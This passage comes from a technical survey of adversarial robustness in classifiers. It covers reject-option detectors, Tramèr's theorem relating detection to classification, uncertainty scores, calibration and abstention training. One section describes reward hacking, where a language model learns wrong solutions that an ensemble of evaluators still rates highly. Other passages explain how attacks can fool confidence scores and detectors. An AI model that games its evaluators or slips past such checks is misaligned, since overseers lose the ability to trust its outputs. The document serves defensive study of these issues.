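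The claims made for 12 of the 14 detectors implied classifiers more robust than any then known. In 2019, for example, Miller and colleagues claimed that their CIFAR-10 detector had 75% accuracy at an ℓ2 distance of 2.9. (The ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values.) By the theorem, this implies a slow classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45. The best classifier Tramèr could find had 30% accuracy at that distance. Either the detector was much weaker than Miller and colleagues thought, or their result implied a breakthrough in classification that they didn't report.

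Tramèr favours the second explanation for most of the 12, because most of the papers tested only fixed attacks that ignored the detector. One claim, of good results for a detector on MNIST digits at an ℓ2 distance of 8.9, can be refuted without a theorem. That distance is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker allowed to change an image that much can usually replace it with a real example of the wrong digit.

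The classifier scores in the audit date from 2022, and some have since improved. Croce and colleagues list no results at an ℓ2 distance of 1.45, so the 30% cannot be updated directly. But a network's accuracy under attack can only fall as the budget grows, so results at smaller budgets are enough to check several of the other claims. Lee and colleagues claimed 81% for their 2018 detector on CIFAR-10 at 20/255, which implies a classifier with 81% at 10/255. The best listed network reaches only 73.71% at the smaller budget of 8/255. Yin and colleagues claimed 90% for their 2020 detector at an ℓ2 distance of 1.7, which implies 90% at 0.85, while the best listed network reaches 84.97% at 0.5. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the claim for Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector implies 76% at 5/255, and the best listed network reaches 59.68% at 4/255.

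The leaderboard may not reflect the latest work. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) analysed all 98 of the leaderboard's adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks for the 8/255 budget, and none was newer than 2024.

More recent detector papers often report attacks that target the rejection rule, and their numbers are easier to believe. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, measure how inconsistent an input's representations are across a network's layers. Their score separated attacked CIFAR-10 images from ordinary ones almost perfectly when AutoAttack targeted only the label. They then attacked the label and the score together at 8/255, with the threshold set to reject 5% of ordinary images. The system withstood this attack on only 21% to 23% of the images that the network had labelled correctly. This implies a slow classifier with at most 23% accuracy at 4/255, which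 would not be surprising.

With an adversarially trained network, the same detector withstood the attack on about 93% of the images that the network had labelled correctly before the attack. To apply the theorem, a buyer needs the share of all images. If the network labels 85% of unaltered images correctly, that share is 79%, before subtracting any images that the detector wrongly rejects. This would match the best classifier in Tramèr's audit at half the distance. A result this strong would be a reason to try a stronger attack before relying on it.

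The audit also allows a rough estimate of how many errors rejection without penalty could prevent. The classifier that scored 79% at 4/255 came from a 2021 paper. That paper's best network trained without outside images reaches 64.58% at 8/255 on RobustBench. A detector built with the same techniques could therefore score about 14 percentage points higher than that network at 8/255 before its results became surprising. The true figure is probably a little lower, because Tramèr measured the 79% with only one of the attacks in AutoAttack.

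### What a certified detector achieved

Certified results allow a cleaner comparison because they are proven, so a stronger attack can't overturn them. In *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021) built a certified detector by giving a network an extra "reject" output. One term in the training loss covers the worst change within the budget, and it is low if either the true class or the reject output scores higher than the wrong classes. The network therefore doesn't have to label every altered image correctly, as long as it rejects the ones it would get wrong.

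Tramèr compared this detector with a certified classifier by Zhang and colleagues at half the distance, both on CIFAR-10:

| Detector's budget | Detector's certified accuracy | Classifier's budget | Classifier's certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 4/255 | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 8/255 | 33% |

The theorem implies that a slow detector at the full distance can match the classifier's result at half the distance, and the fast detector came within two percentage points of that result both times. At a fixed budget of 8/255, the table shows the classifier certifying 33% of images and the detector 37%, so rejection gained four of the six points that the slow construction would provide.

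This close match is encouraging, but the theorem doesn't imply it. Given unlimited time, anyone can certify a robust classifier by checking every image within the perturbation budget, so a slow certified classifier that is much better than the current ones would not be very surprising.

### How the saving shrinks when rejection has a cost

Tramèr's factor of two assumes that rejecting an altered input is always free. Chen and colleagues proved a more general theorem for their curve of robust error, on which a rejection counts as an error if it follows a change of up to αε. Their system starts with an ordinary classifier and rejects every input within δε of its decision boundary, where δ is between 0 and 1. Its error at α is no greater than the original classifier's robust error at this distance:

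ε′ = the larger of (α + δ)ε and (1 − δ)ε.

Each term covers one way the system can fail. If an attacker causes a rejection with a change of at most αε, the altered input is within δε of the boundary, so the original input is within (α + δ)ε of one that the classifier labels differently. If the attacker gets a wrong label accepted after a change of up to ε, the altered input must be more than δε past the boundary. Moving it a fraction δ of the way back to the original leaves the label wrong, and the result is at most (1 − δ)ε from the original. Either way, the original classifier must make an error within ε′ of the original input. Chen and colleagues state the theorem for two classes, but this argument works for any number.

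When rejection is free, α is 0. Choosing δ = 1/2 makes both terms ε/2, which is Tramèr's second theorem. For other values of α, the best choice is δ = (1 − α)/2, which makes both terms equal to (1 + α)ε/2. At a budget of 8/255, this gives:

| α | Largest change after which a rejection is an error | Width of the rejected band on each side of the boundary | Distance the original classifier must withstand |
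|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 4/255 | 4/255 |
| 1/8 | 1/255 | 3.5/255 | 4.5/255 |
| 1/2 | 4/255 | 2/255 | 6/255 |
| 1 | 8/255 | 0 | 8/255 |

The draft requirement corresponds to the second row, so in principle its reject option almost halves the robustness needed. The saving disappears if every rejection within the budget counts as an error.

The earlier example of two images a distance d apart shows why no method can always do better. The system has to label each image correctly after any change of up to αε, and it must not accept the other image's label after any change of up to ε. These two distances must add up to less than d, so (1 + α)ε < d. A classifier without a reject option can withstand changes of up to d/2. The system can therefore meet its requirements on these images only if a classifier without a reject option could withstand changes of up to (1 + α)ε/2.

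Because the best δ depends on α, a system designed on the assumption that rejection carries no penalty can perform badly when it does. With δ = 1/2, the guarantee at α = 1 requires the original classifier to withstand perturbations of 1.5ε, more than it would need to withstand without a reject option.

This explains why one version of Chen and colleagues' method did well on MNIST with free rejection and badly at α = 1. At a budget of 0.3, it rejected digits within about 0.1 of the boundary, so δ was 1/3. For any α up to 1/3, the underlying network only had to withstand changes of 0.2. At α = 1 it would have needed to withstand changes of 0.4, and at a budget of 0.4 the same kind of network with a confidence threshold failed on every test digit.

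On CIFAR-10, the 5% limit on rejecting correctly labelled images kept the saving small. It allowed a band of only 1.4/255 on each side of the boundary, so the theorem requires robustness at 6.6/255, compared with 4/255 for the ideal band. The error with free rejection was 43.3%, compared with 50.0% for an adversarially trained network with a confidence threshold. Searching for differently labelled neighbours also takes ten gradient steps per image before the system can accept or reject it.

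The number of errors a smaller distance prevents depends on the data. If the original classifier makes no errors on unaltered inputs and rejection is free, a narrow enough band helps on exactly the inputs whose distance from the boundary is between (1 − δ)ε and ε. A data set with few such inputs gains little.

### The cost on ordinary inputs

A wider band also catches more ordinary inputs. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, proved that this trade-off doesn't depend on how a system chooses what to reject. They consider a two-class classifier with fixed decision boundaries and enlarge its rejection region. Like Laidlaw and Feizi, they count rejections as errors on unaltered inputs (nominal error) but not on altered ones (adversarial error).

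Enlarging the rejection region raises the nominal error by the share of all unaltered inputs that fall in the added part and were previously labelled correctly. It lowers the adversarial error by the share of all altered inputs that fall there and were previously mislabelled. Suppose the added part contains 30 of 1,000 unaltered inputs, all previously labelled correctly, and 80 of 1,000 altered inputs, all previously mislabelled. The nominal error rises by three percentage points and the adversarial error falls by eight.

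Al Makdah and colleagues conclude that rejection can improve robustness only by reducing ordinary performance. This holds only if some ordinary inputs fall in the added rejection region, which their proof assumes. Chen and colleagues give an example in which none do. Their classifier makes no errors on unaltered inputs, all of which are at least 3ε/4 from its decision boundary. If the system rejects everything within ε/4 of the boundary, it still accepts every unaltered input and never accepts a wrong label within the budget. Real image classifiers rarely meet these conditions, as the narrow band on CIFAR-10 shows.

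The proof also keeps the altered inputs fixed while the rejection region grows. A real attacker would look for another altered input that the system still accepts and mislabels. The adversarial error can't rise, because the larger region leaves fewer such inputs, but it may stay the same.

Al Makdah and colleagues checked the trade-off on MNIST with four networks that differed in how sharply their outputs could change with the input. As they raised the confidence threshold above 0.5, nominal error rose and adversarial error fell for all four, until the networks rejected everything. In a simpler example with one measurement per input, a rejection region placed by their formula gave a lower adversarial error than one placed arbitrarily, at the same nominal error.

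Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, in addition to the loss from rejecting some of them. Bunzel found that CIFAR-10 networks made robust for the 8/255 budget were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than conventional networks of the same or a similar design. Al Makdah and colleagues leave open whether adjusting the decision boundary and the rejection region together would give a better trade-off.

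### Where the factor of two does not apply

Tramèr's first proof relies on the triangle inequality, which guarantees that two successive changes of size ε/2 add up to a change of at most ε. Some realistic attacks have no such measure of size. For example, an attacker might cover part of an image with a patch, such as a sticker on a road sign. Two patches in opposite corners don't combine into one small patch, so a buyer can't use the theorem to estimate how much robustness a reject option saves against stickers.

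The second proof also needs a point halfway between any two inputs. Under the usual distances between images, such a point exists if colour values can vary continuously. Stored images have whole-number colour values, so there is no image halfway between two that differ by a single step.

Both theorems concern ordinary inputs that have a true label and then change by a limited amount, so they don't cover out-of-distribution inputs that have no right label. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) partly extends the reasoning to those inputs. It argues that anyone who has labelled data and can robustly detect out-of-distribution inputs can also classify robustly. If so, robust detection isn't an easy alternative to robust classification, but the argument gives no estimate of how many out-of-distribution inputs a given detector will miss.

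Tramèr also left open whether slower computation could make classifiers more robust. If it could, a detector's reported robustness might greatly exceed that of today's classifiers at half the distance and still be correct, without implying a breakthrough in fast classification. RobustBench can't settle this, because Croce and colleagues exclude defences that run an optimization loop on each input, as Tramèr's constructed classifier would. They exclude such defences because they often make attacks harder to run without making the system much more robust.

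## Choosing the uncertainty score and knowing what calibration promises

Tramèr's constructed detector searches every input near the one it receives before deciding whether to reject it. Deployed systems use an uncertainty score that takes less computation, usually one or a few runs of the network. The reject option makes a system more robust only if this score crosses its threshold on attacked inputs that the network mislabels. Researchers designed the common scores to catch ordinary mistakes, and an attack can cause a mistake without producing any of the signs these scores measure.

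### Scores from a single network

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities:

p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K)).

*Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) defines the simplest uncertainty score as 1 minus the largest class probability. This score depends only on the gaps between logits. With ten classes, a leading logit that is 3 above each of the others gives a top probability of 69%, and a lead of 10 gives 99.96%.

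An attack that raises the loss pushes the true class's logit down relative to the others. It can continue after a wrong class takes the lead and make that lead very large. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) found that a conventionally trained CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 94.9% on unaltered test images and 100.0% on images attacked with a budget of about 25/255. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the unaltered images also accepted practically all the attacked ones.

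Sometimes the score hardly varies. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes a text classifier with 87.9% accuracy on unaltered inputs, whose average confidence was 99.97% on those inputs and 99.91% on attacked ones.

Entropy uses all the probabilities:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + p_K log₂ p_K).

Entropy is 0 bits when one class has all the probability, and 3.32 bits when ten classes are equally likely. Two inputs with a top probability of 60% can have very different entropies. If one other class has the remaining 40%, the entropy is 0.97 bits, and if nine other classes share it equally, the entropy is 2.24 bits. Entropy can therefore distinguish uncertainty between two classes from uncertainty spread across many, although Chow's rule treats both inputs alike. Entropy adds little protection against confident errors. Once the top probability reaches 99%,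 the entropy over ten classes is at most about 0.11 bits, so an attack that produces a very confident wrong answer evades both scores.

Evidential networks replace the softmax with a nonnegative amount of evidence e_k for each of K classes. The numbers e_k + 1 are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of class probabilities. If S is the sum of these parameters, the estimated probability of class k is (e_k + 1)/S, and the uncertainty score is K/S. With ten classes and no evidence, every class gets 10% and the uncertainty is 1. With 90 units of evidence for one class, that class gets 91% and the uncertainty is 0.1. With 45 units for each of two classes, the uncertainty is still 0.1, but each of those two classes gets only 46%.

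The Dirichlet score can separate an ambiguous input, which has plenty of conflicting evidence, from an unfamiliar one, which has little evidence for any class. But this "evidence" is just a network output, and unless training specifically prevents it, a small change to the input can produce a lot of evidence for the wrong class.

### Disagreement between networks

An ensemble runs several separately trained networks and treats disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with one network by randomly switching off some of its units on each of several runs. Kang and colleagues give the usual way to split the resulting uncertainty:

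entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the individual predictions + mutual information.

The mutual information measures disagreement, and researchers commonly interpret it as epistemic uncertainty. Suppose two networks classify a digit as a 4 or a 9. If both give each class 50%, the average prediction and the individual predictions all have an entropy of 1 bit, so the mutual information is 0. If one network gives 100% to 4 and the other gives 100% to 9, the average is again 50% for each class, but the individual entropies are 0, so the mutual information is 1 bit.

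The doctoral thesis *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026) varies a single network more systematically, changing its weights only in directions that leave its outputs on the training data nearly the same. If the output for a new input still varies a lot, the training data did not determine the answer. The thesis reports state-of-the-art calibration and out-of-distribution detection for large models, and argues that larger models and datasets reduce miscalibration without removing its cause.

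Disagreement doesn't help if an attacker finds a change that makes every member predict the same wrong label. Members that share training data or most of their weights are likely to share weaknesses too. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* that a 2021 attack on confidence had already defeated both ensembles and dropout.

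### Confidence far from the training data

Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU network's confidence can rise towards 100% as inputs become less like the training data. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. A network of these units divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

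For almost any input x, the scaled input αx eventually enters one region and stays there as α grows, because the regions are convex and finite in number. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate, and the class with the highest rate pulls further ahead. If two classes have logits 2α and α, for example, the confidence is 73% at α = 1 and 99.995% at α = 10. The proof needs only the weak condition that no two classes' logits differ by just a constant in any region.

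The theorem doesn't apply directly to images because pixel values have a limited range, as *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) also notes. To test how much this matters, Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of random noise images until their CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 8.1. Most of the resulting images had values outside the valid range, but after the researchers forced these back into it, the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the images.

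*On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) proves that other uncertainty scores for ReLU networks, including scores that combine several models, also settle at fixed values far from the data. The models in an ensemble therefore won't necessarily keep disagreeing more as inputs move further away.

Many newer networks, including most language models, use smooth units such as GELU instead of ReLU. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) finds that a trained GELU network diverges on both sides, much as a ReLU network does, even though a single GELU unit grows on one side and flattens on the other.

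Layer normalization, which rescales the values in a layer to a standard mean and spread, makes a bigger difference. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that a single layer norm keeps a network's expected output bounded however far the input is from the training data. Their proof covers infinitely wide regression networks trained to convergence, and ordinary small networks behaved similarly in experiments. They also showed that the guarantee depends on the training process, since a network with a layer norm can reach the lowest possible training loss and still have unbounded outputs.

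If a bound on a network's outputs allows one of ten logits to lead the others by 10, the network can still be 99.96% confident about an input that resembles nothing in its training data. Developers need a different design to guarantee low confidence on such inputs. Hein and colleagues proved that radial basis function networks provide this guarantee. Their logits are sums of terms that shrink with distance from each training example, so every logit is near zero far from all the examples, and each of K classes gets a probability of about 1/K. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class that dominates the others far from the data.

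### Distance and density scores

A score can also directly measure how far an input is from the training data. Most distance scores use the input's features, which are the activations it produces in a late layer. A common version measures the distance from these features to the nearest class average, adjusted for how widely that class spreads in each direction. A density score fits a probability distribution to the training features and flags inputs where the density is low. Both can flag an unfamiliar input even when the classifier scores one class far above the others. However, a small change to the pixels can cause a large change in the features, and an attacker can search for a pixel change that gives an image features typical of the wrong class.

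Distance in pixel space is much harder to manipulate. By the triangle inequality, a change of size ε can alter the distance to the nearest training image by at most ε, so an attacker can't use a small change to bring a faraway image close to the training data. But pixel distance won't flag small changes to ordinary images.

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, describe a similar limit in an earlier method that builds density estimates into a classifier. That method guarantees nearly uniform probabilities far from the training data, but gives no meaningful guarantee for images close to it. They also show that a classifier with low confidence on an unfamiliar image may not have low confidence on slightly altered versions of it. One classifier was suitably unsure about a photograph of a chimpanzee, but became overconfident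 after changes of at most 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

### What calibration promises

A developer may try to justify a confidence threshold by showing that the confidence is well calibrated, so that about 90% of the answers with 90% confidence are correct. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). As Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, define it, the calculation sorts n answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin by its number of answers n_m:

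ECE = sum over bins m of (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − average confidence_m|.

Suppose 1,000 answers fall into two bins. The 600 in the first have an average confidence of 95%, and 90% of them are right. The 400 in the second have an average confidence of 70%, and 75% of them are right. Both gaps are five percentage points, so the ECE is 5%. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) also uses a version that counts only bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. Here that gives 0.6 × 5, or 3%.

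Calibration guarantees are averages over one distribution of inputs, and an attacker can choose inputs from another. Suppose a system accepts 900,000 ordinary inputs at 99% confidence and gets 99% of them right. It is perfectly calibrated on these inputs, yet 9,000 of its answers are confident errors. An attacker who finds one of those 9,000 inputs can submit it repeatedly, and the system will be wrong every time, even though it is still calibrated on ordinary inputs.

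If the attacker submits the misclassified input 100,000 times, accuracy over the million accepted inputs falls to 89.1%, while the average confidence stays at 99%. He doesn't have to change a pixel or know anything about the network. If he can recognise a wrong answer, he needs to try only about 100 ordinary inputs on average to find one.

Calibration can also change without an attacker when inputs come from a different dataset. Yaldiz and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 500 examples of safe and unsafe prompts. Its ECE was 3.5% on other prompts from the same dataset and 11.9% on prompts from a different one. A model they fine-tuned on commonsense questions had a lower ECE on a new dataset (4.6%) than on the original (7.4%). A developer therefore has to measure calibration on each source of inputs.

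Even within one source, an average can hide overconfidence. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) found that averaging over all the steps of multi-step tasks concealed overconfidence that language models showed only late in the tasks.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a score can rank inputs. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which half of all answers were correct and one estimator always gave a confidence of 50%. Its ECE was zero, but its scores didn't separate right answers from wrong ones, so a threshold would have accepted everything or nothing. Recalibrating scores with an increasing function leaves their ranking unchanged, so the system can't separate attacked inputs any better than before. Basic conformal prediction, which outputs a set of likely labels, also relies on new inputs resembling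 the calibration data.

### Confidence in language models

A language model that writes free text has no fixed set of classes, so developers can instead estimate its confidence from the probabilities of the words in its answer, ask it to state its confidence, or sample several answers and measure how often they agree in meaning. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten levels of stated confidence, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The top level covers 90% to 100%, so developers who used this scale couldn't set a threshold of 99%.

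Stated confidence can be a weak signal even on ordinary tasks. Lin and colleagues found that it didn't consistently predict failures better than a baseline that used only the number of steps the agent had taken.

Xia and colleagues tested ten methods for estimating confidence on 11 language models, leaving out methods that rely on repeated sampling. Most methods gave similar scores when the wording of the prompt or the answer changed, as they should. But most scores also changed little when the meaning of the answer changed, which suggests that they depend more on the question than on the answer. If so, an attack that changes the answer to an easy-looking question may leave the confidence high.

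Surrounding text can change a model's stated confidence even when the reasoning stays the same. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) gave a model identical partial solutions in different contexts and asked how confident it was. On average, the model was less confident when it saw the problem without the additional context. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) traces stated confidence to information that the model stores earlier in the text and retrieves when asked. It does not test whether an instruction to respond "confidently" or "uncertainly" would alter the result, which matters if an attacker can add text to the prompt.

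When a model answers questions about images, an attacker can change its confidence without changing its answer. Khanmohammadi and colleagues altered images by at most 8/255 and required every character of the answer to stay the same. When the attacker knew which answers were right, the confidence score was worse than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones in 83 of 84 tests. Using a separate model to check the answers helped only as long as the attacker couldn't reach that model too.

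### How reinforcement learning affects calibration

Many reasoning models go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which gives a response a reward of 1 if a program finds the final answer correct and 0 otherwise. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way and tested it on competition mathematics. Its average confidence rose from about 88% to more than 98%, and the part of its calibration error due to overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

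They explain that a model can earn the maximum reward by putting all its probability on a single correct response, so the reward gives it no reason to keep any on alternatives. The resulting certainty can extend to similar questions that the model gets wrong. They also prove that, for an overconfident model whose confidence is positively related to correctness, the update that improves accuracy conflicts with the one that improves calibration.

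One remedy is to have the model state its confidence after its reasoning, and to reward the reasoning and the confidence separately. The confidence reward uses both the correctness of each answer and the share of correct answers among several attempts at the same question. This method gave an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.128, compared with 0.435 for the original model, and its accuracy matched that of ordinary reinforcement learning.

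Yaldiz and colleagues found that ECE can fall after reinforcement learning even when the confidence scores are no more informative. On commonsense questions, the ECE of Qwen3-1.7B fell from 29.9% to 24.4%, mainly because its accuracy rose from 67.5% to 73.7% while most of its confidence scores stayed close to 100%. Supervised fine-tuning, which trained the model directly on the correct choices, reduced the ECE to 7.4% with an accuracy of 68.6%.

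They attribute the overconfidence to the reasoning model reaching its answer before it writes the final choice. The final choice only repeats that answer, so its probability is high whether the answer is right or wrong. This makes the probability a poor score for rejecting inputs.

Sampling several answers may not help either. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning can concentrate most of a model's probability on single outputs. Repeated samples would then agree even when the answer is wrong.

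Developers can also choose the direction of the bias. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) gives conditions under which rewards encourage both accuracy and calibration, and describes others that favour underconfidence or overconfidence. An underconfident model rejects more inputs at a fixed threshold, but it separates attacked inputs from ordinary ones better only if the attacked inputs' scores fall further.

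### Reward models that share an error

Reward models show what can happen to a disagreement score when a search process exploits its errors. A reward model rates a language model's responses, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. Like an attack, training can find responses that the reward model overrates, even if nobody intends it.

A common defence is to average several reward models, or judges, and treat disagreement as a warning. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse this by splitting each judge's error into a part c that all judges share and an independent part u. For J judges:

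variance of the average's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) × Var(u)

Disagreement among judges doesn't measure the error they share. If four judges all overrate a response by two points, their scores are identical and their average is two points too high. If two overrate it by two points and the other two underrate it by two points, their scores differ widely but their average is exactly right.

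Afrin and Shihab proved that the judges' shared error can't be detected from their scores alone. Judges that all overrate a response by two points give the same scores as accurate judges rating a response that is two points better. Telling these cases apart requires an outside measure of quality or a further assumption about the errors.

Adding judges helps less when their errors are correlated. In one test, four judges reduced the variance of the error about as much as 1.5 independent judges would. If additional judges had the same average correlation, even an unlimited number would reduce it only as much as 1.8 independent ones.

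The remaining error does more damage when a system chooses among more responses. If it picks the highest-rated of K responses, the bound on the expected overrating, apart from any constant bias, grows as √(2 log K). Going from 10 to 1,000 responses raises the bound from 2.1 to 3.7 standard deviations of the average's error.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports the problem during training. The rating from an ensemble of evaluators kept rising while the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell. The model had learned patterns of reasoning that most evaluators rated highly even though the solutions were wrong, so disagreement among the evaluators would have given little warning.

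Ensembles are still useful when their members make different errors. With five judges instead of one, Afrin and Shihab's system selected correct GSM8K answers 2.8 percentage points more often. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that ensembles of unbiased reward models approach the best achievable result as they grow, but warns that models fine-tuned from the same base may share mistakes. Image classifiers trained on the same photographs may too. A developer who relies on disagreement between classifiers should measure how often an attack that fools one also fools the rest.

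### Choosing a score when inputs may be hostile

Top probability is a sensible starting point because it needs no extra computation and is easy to attack with gradients, so it is easier to test thoroughly. It can also work reasonably well on an adversarially trained network, as it did in Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests. Entropy is worth using instead if the fallback handles uncertainty between two classes differently from uncertainty across many.

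Dirichlet evidence can help decide what to do with rejected inputs. For example, a person might resolve an ambiguous scan, while an unfamiliar one might need a different test. Before using the evidence this way, the developer has to show that attacked inputs don't receive high evidence for a wrong class.

Ensembles are most useful when their members differ in ways that make them harder to attack together. Five networks that receive the same altered photograph need five times as much compute as one, and may all fail on it. One network with a separate, protected sensor could improve robustness more than several extra copies would.

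A score based on pixel distance, or on a network whose confidence provably falls with distance, is useful against inputs far from the training data because the attacker has limited control over it. Detecting small changes to ordinary images requires a second score. If the system rejects an input when either score flags it, the attacker must get past both, but the system also rejects more ordinary inputs. If each score rejects 5% of ordinary inputs, the two together can reject up to 10%, which would exceed the draft requirement's limit. The developer would then have to loosen both thresholds, which might let some attacked inputs through.

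For language models, stated confidence and agreement among sampled answers both work without access to the model's internal values, though measuring agreement requires several runs. If the developer can retrain the model, training with separate rewards for accuracy and confidence gives a better basis for a threshold than the probability of the last word, but it doesn't make the score resistant to attack.

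## Training a classifier to be unsure under attack

Ordinary adversarial training trains a network to label every altered image correctly and as confidently as possible. If the system can reject inputs, a developer could instead train the network to be unsure about altered images, so that a confidence threshold rejects them. Several methods do this, but most have done no better under the strongest published attacks on CIFAR-10 than ordinary adversarial training followed by a confidence threshold.

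### Lower confidence for larger changes

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, introduced CCAT, the defence that rejects slightly altered versions of nearly every MNIST digit. Each training batch goes through four steps:

1. Leave half the images unaltered, with their normal labels.
2. For each of the others, search within the budget ε for the change δ that gives some wrong class the highest confidence.
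3. Replace the label of the altered image with a mixture: λ × (100% for the true class) + (1 − λ) × (equal probability for every class).
4. Adjust the network to match the targets on both halves.

The weight λ depends on the size of the change:

λ = (1 − min(1, size of δ / ε))^ρ.

Stutz and colleagues set ρ to 10, which makes the target fall steeply. With ten classes, the target for the true class is 64% after a change of ε/20, 41% after ε/10 and about 10% after ε/2, which is no better than chance. The over-rejection on MNIST is therefore close to what the training aims for.

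CCAT trains on only one kind of change, but the low confidence often extends to others. Ordinary adversarial training doesn't train the network on changes outside the budget, and high confidence in one class can't sensibly extend in every direction, because moving far enough eventually leads to images of other classes. A uniform prediction can extend in any direction, and CCAT's target is already almost uniform at half the budget, so a network that continues the pattern keeps its confidence low. Stutz and colleagues illustrated this by gradually blending a 2 into a 7. CCAT's confidence fell soon after the image began to differ from either digit and stayed low in between, while an ordinary adversarially trained network was highly confident throughout. Nothing guarantees this behaviour, so a developer has to test for it.

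CCAT can also avoid a conflict between training examples. Suppose the data consist of two inputs exactly ε apart with different labels, and one of them appears 30% of the time. Adversarial training trains the network towards both labels at both points, so even the best network is wrong on 30% of unaltered inputs. CCAT trains the network towards a uniform prediction on the altered versions instead of towards the other label, so the best network labels both unaltered inputs correctly, although an attacker can still swap one for the other.

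The table compares CCAT with adversarial training in which half the training images were also unaltered. For both networks, the altered training images differed from the originals by at most 0.03 per colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers. The thresholds rejected at most 1% of correctly classified unaltered images, and the attacks tried to maximize confidence in a wrong answer. Except in the last row, the figures are error rates among images for which the attacker could get some version accepted.

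| Attack | SVHN, adversarial training | SVHN, CCAT | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.03 per colour value | 56.0% | 39.1% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| Up to 0.06 per colour value | 88.4% | 53.1% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| ℓ2 distance of up to 2 | 99.4% | 29.0% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| Any change to a three-pixel border | 33.6% | 3.7% | 78.7% | 66.1% |
| Random noise, altered by up to 0.03 (share accepted) | 86.3% | 0.0% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

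CCAT was also more accurate on ordinary images. Without rejection, it mislabelled 10.1% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, compared with 16.6% for adversarial training.

Chen and colleagues later found stronger attacks that erased part of this advantage. At 8/255 (about 0.03), CCAT's error on SVHN was 54.7% with free rejection, compared with 53.9% for adversarial training with a confidence threshold. At 16/255, the errors were 94.5% and 88.2%. The thresholds and error measures differ from those in the table, but CCAT no longer has a large lead on SVHN. Chen and colleagues tested only limits on the change per colour value, so the results for other kinds of change haven't been tested as thoroughly.

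### Learning where to abstain

Laidlaw and Feizi started with a rule that needs no special training, which is to abstain on any input within a distance γ of the network's decision boundary. They proved how γ trades one kind of error for another. Let an image's margin be its distance from the boundary, counted as negative if the network mislabels the image, and let F(m) be the share of unaltered images with a margin below m. Then:

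natural error = F(γ), and adversarial error ≤ F(ε − γ).

For example, with a budget of 8/255 and γ = 3/255, the system mislabels or rejects every unaltered image with a margin below 3/255, and an attacker can succeed only on images with a margin below 5/255. However, the same γ must apply to all images, and checking the distance requires a search on every input.

Their alternative, Combined Abstention Robustness Learning (CARL), adds an "abstain" class to the network's outputs. If p_y is the probability of the true class and p_a the probability of abstaining, the training losses are:

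unaltered image: −log p_y

altered image: −log(p_y + p_a), for the worst change within the budget.

Suppose the network gives an altered image 5% for the true class and 90% for abstaining. The ordinary loss, −log 0.05, would be 3.0, but CARL's is 0.05. The training attack has to find changes that make both probabilities small, since abstaining on an altered image does no harm under this definition. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, CARL had lower natural and adversarial errors than the distance rule. Its networks also usually abstained on pure noise.

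Kato and colleagues' method, *ATRO*, uses a separate rejection function instead of an extra class. Every rejection incurs a penalty of c, so training favours labelling altered images that the classifier can get right. In CARL, labelling these images correctly gives no lower loss than abstaining.

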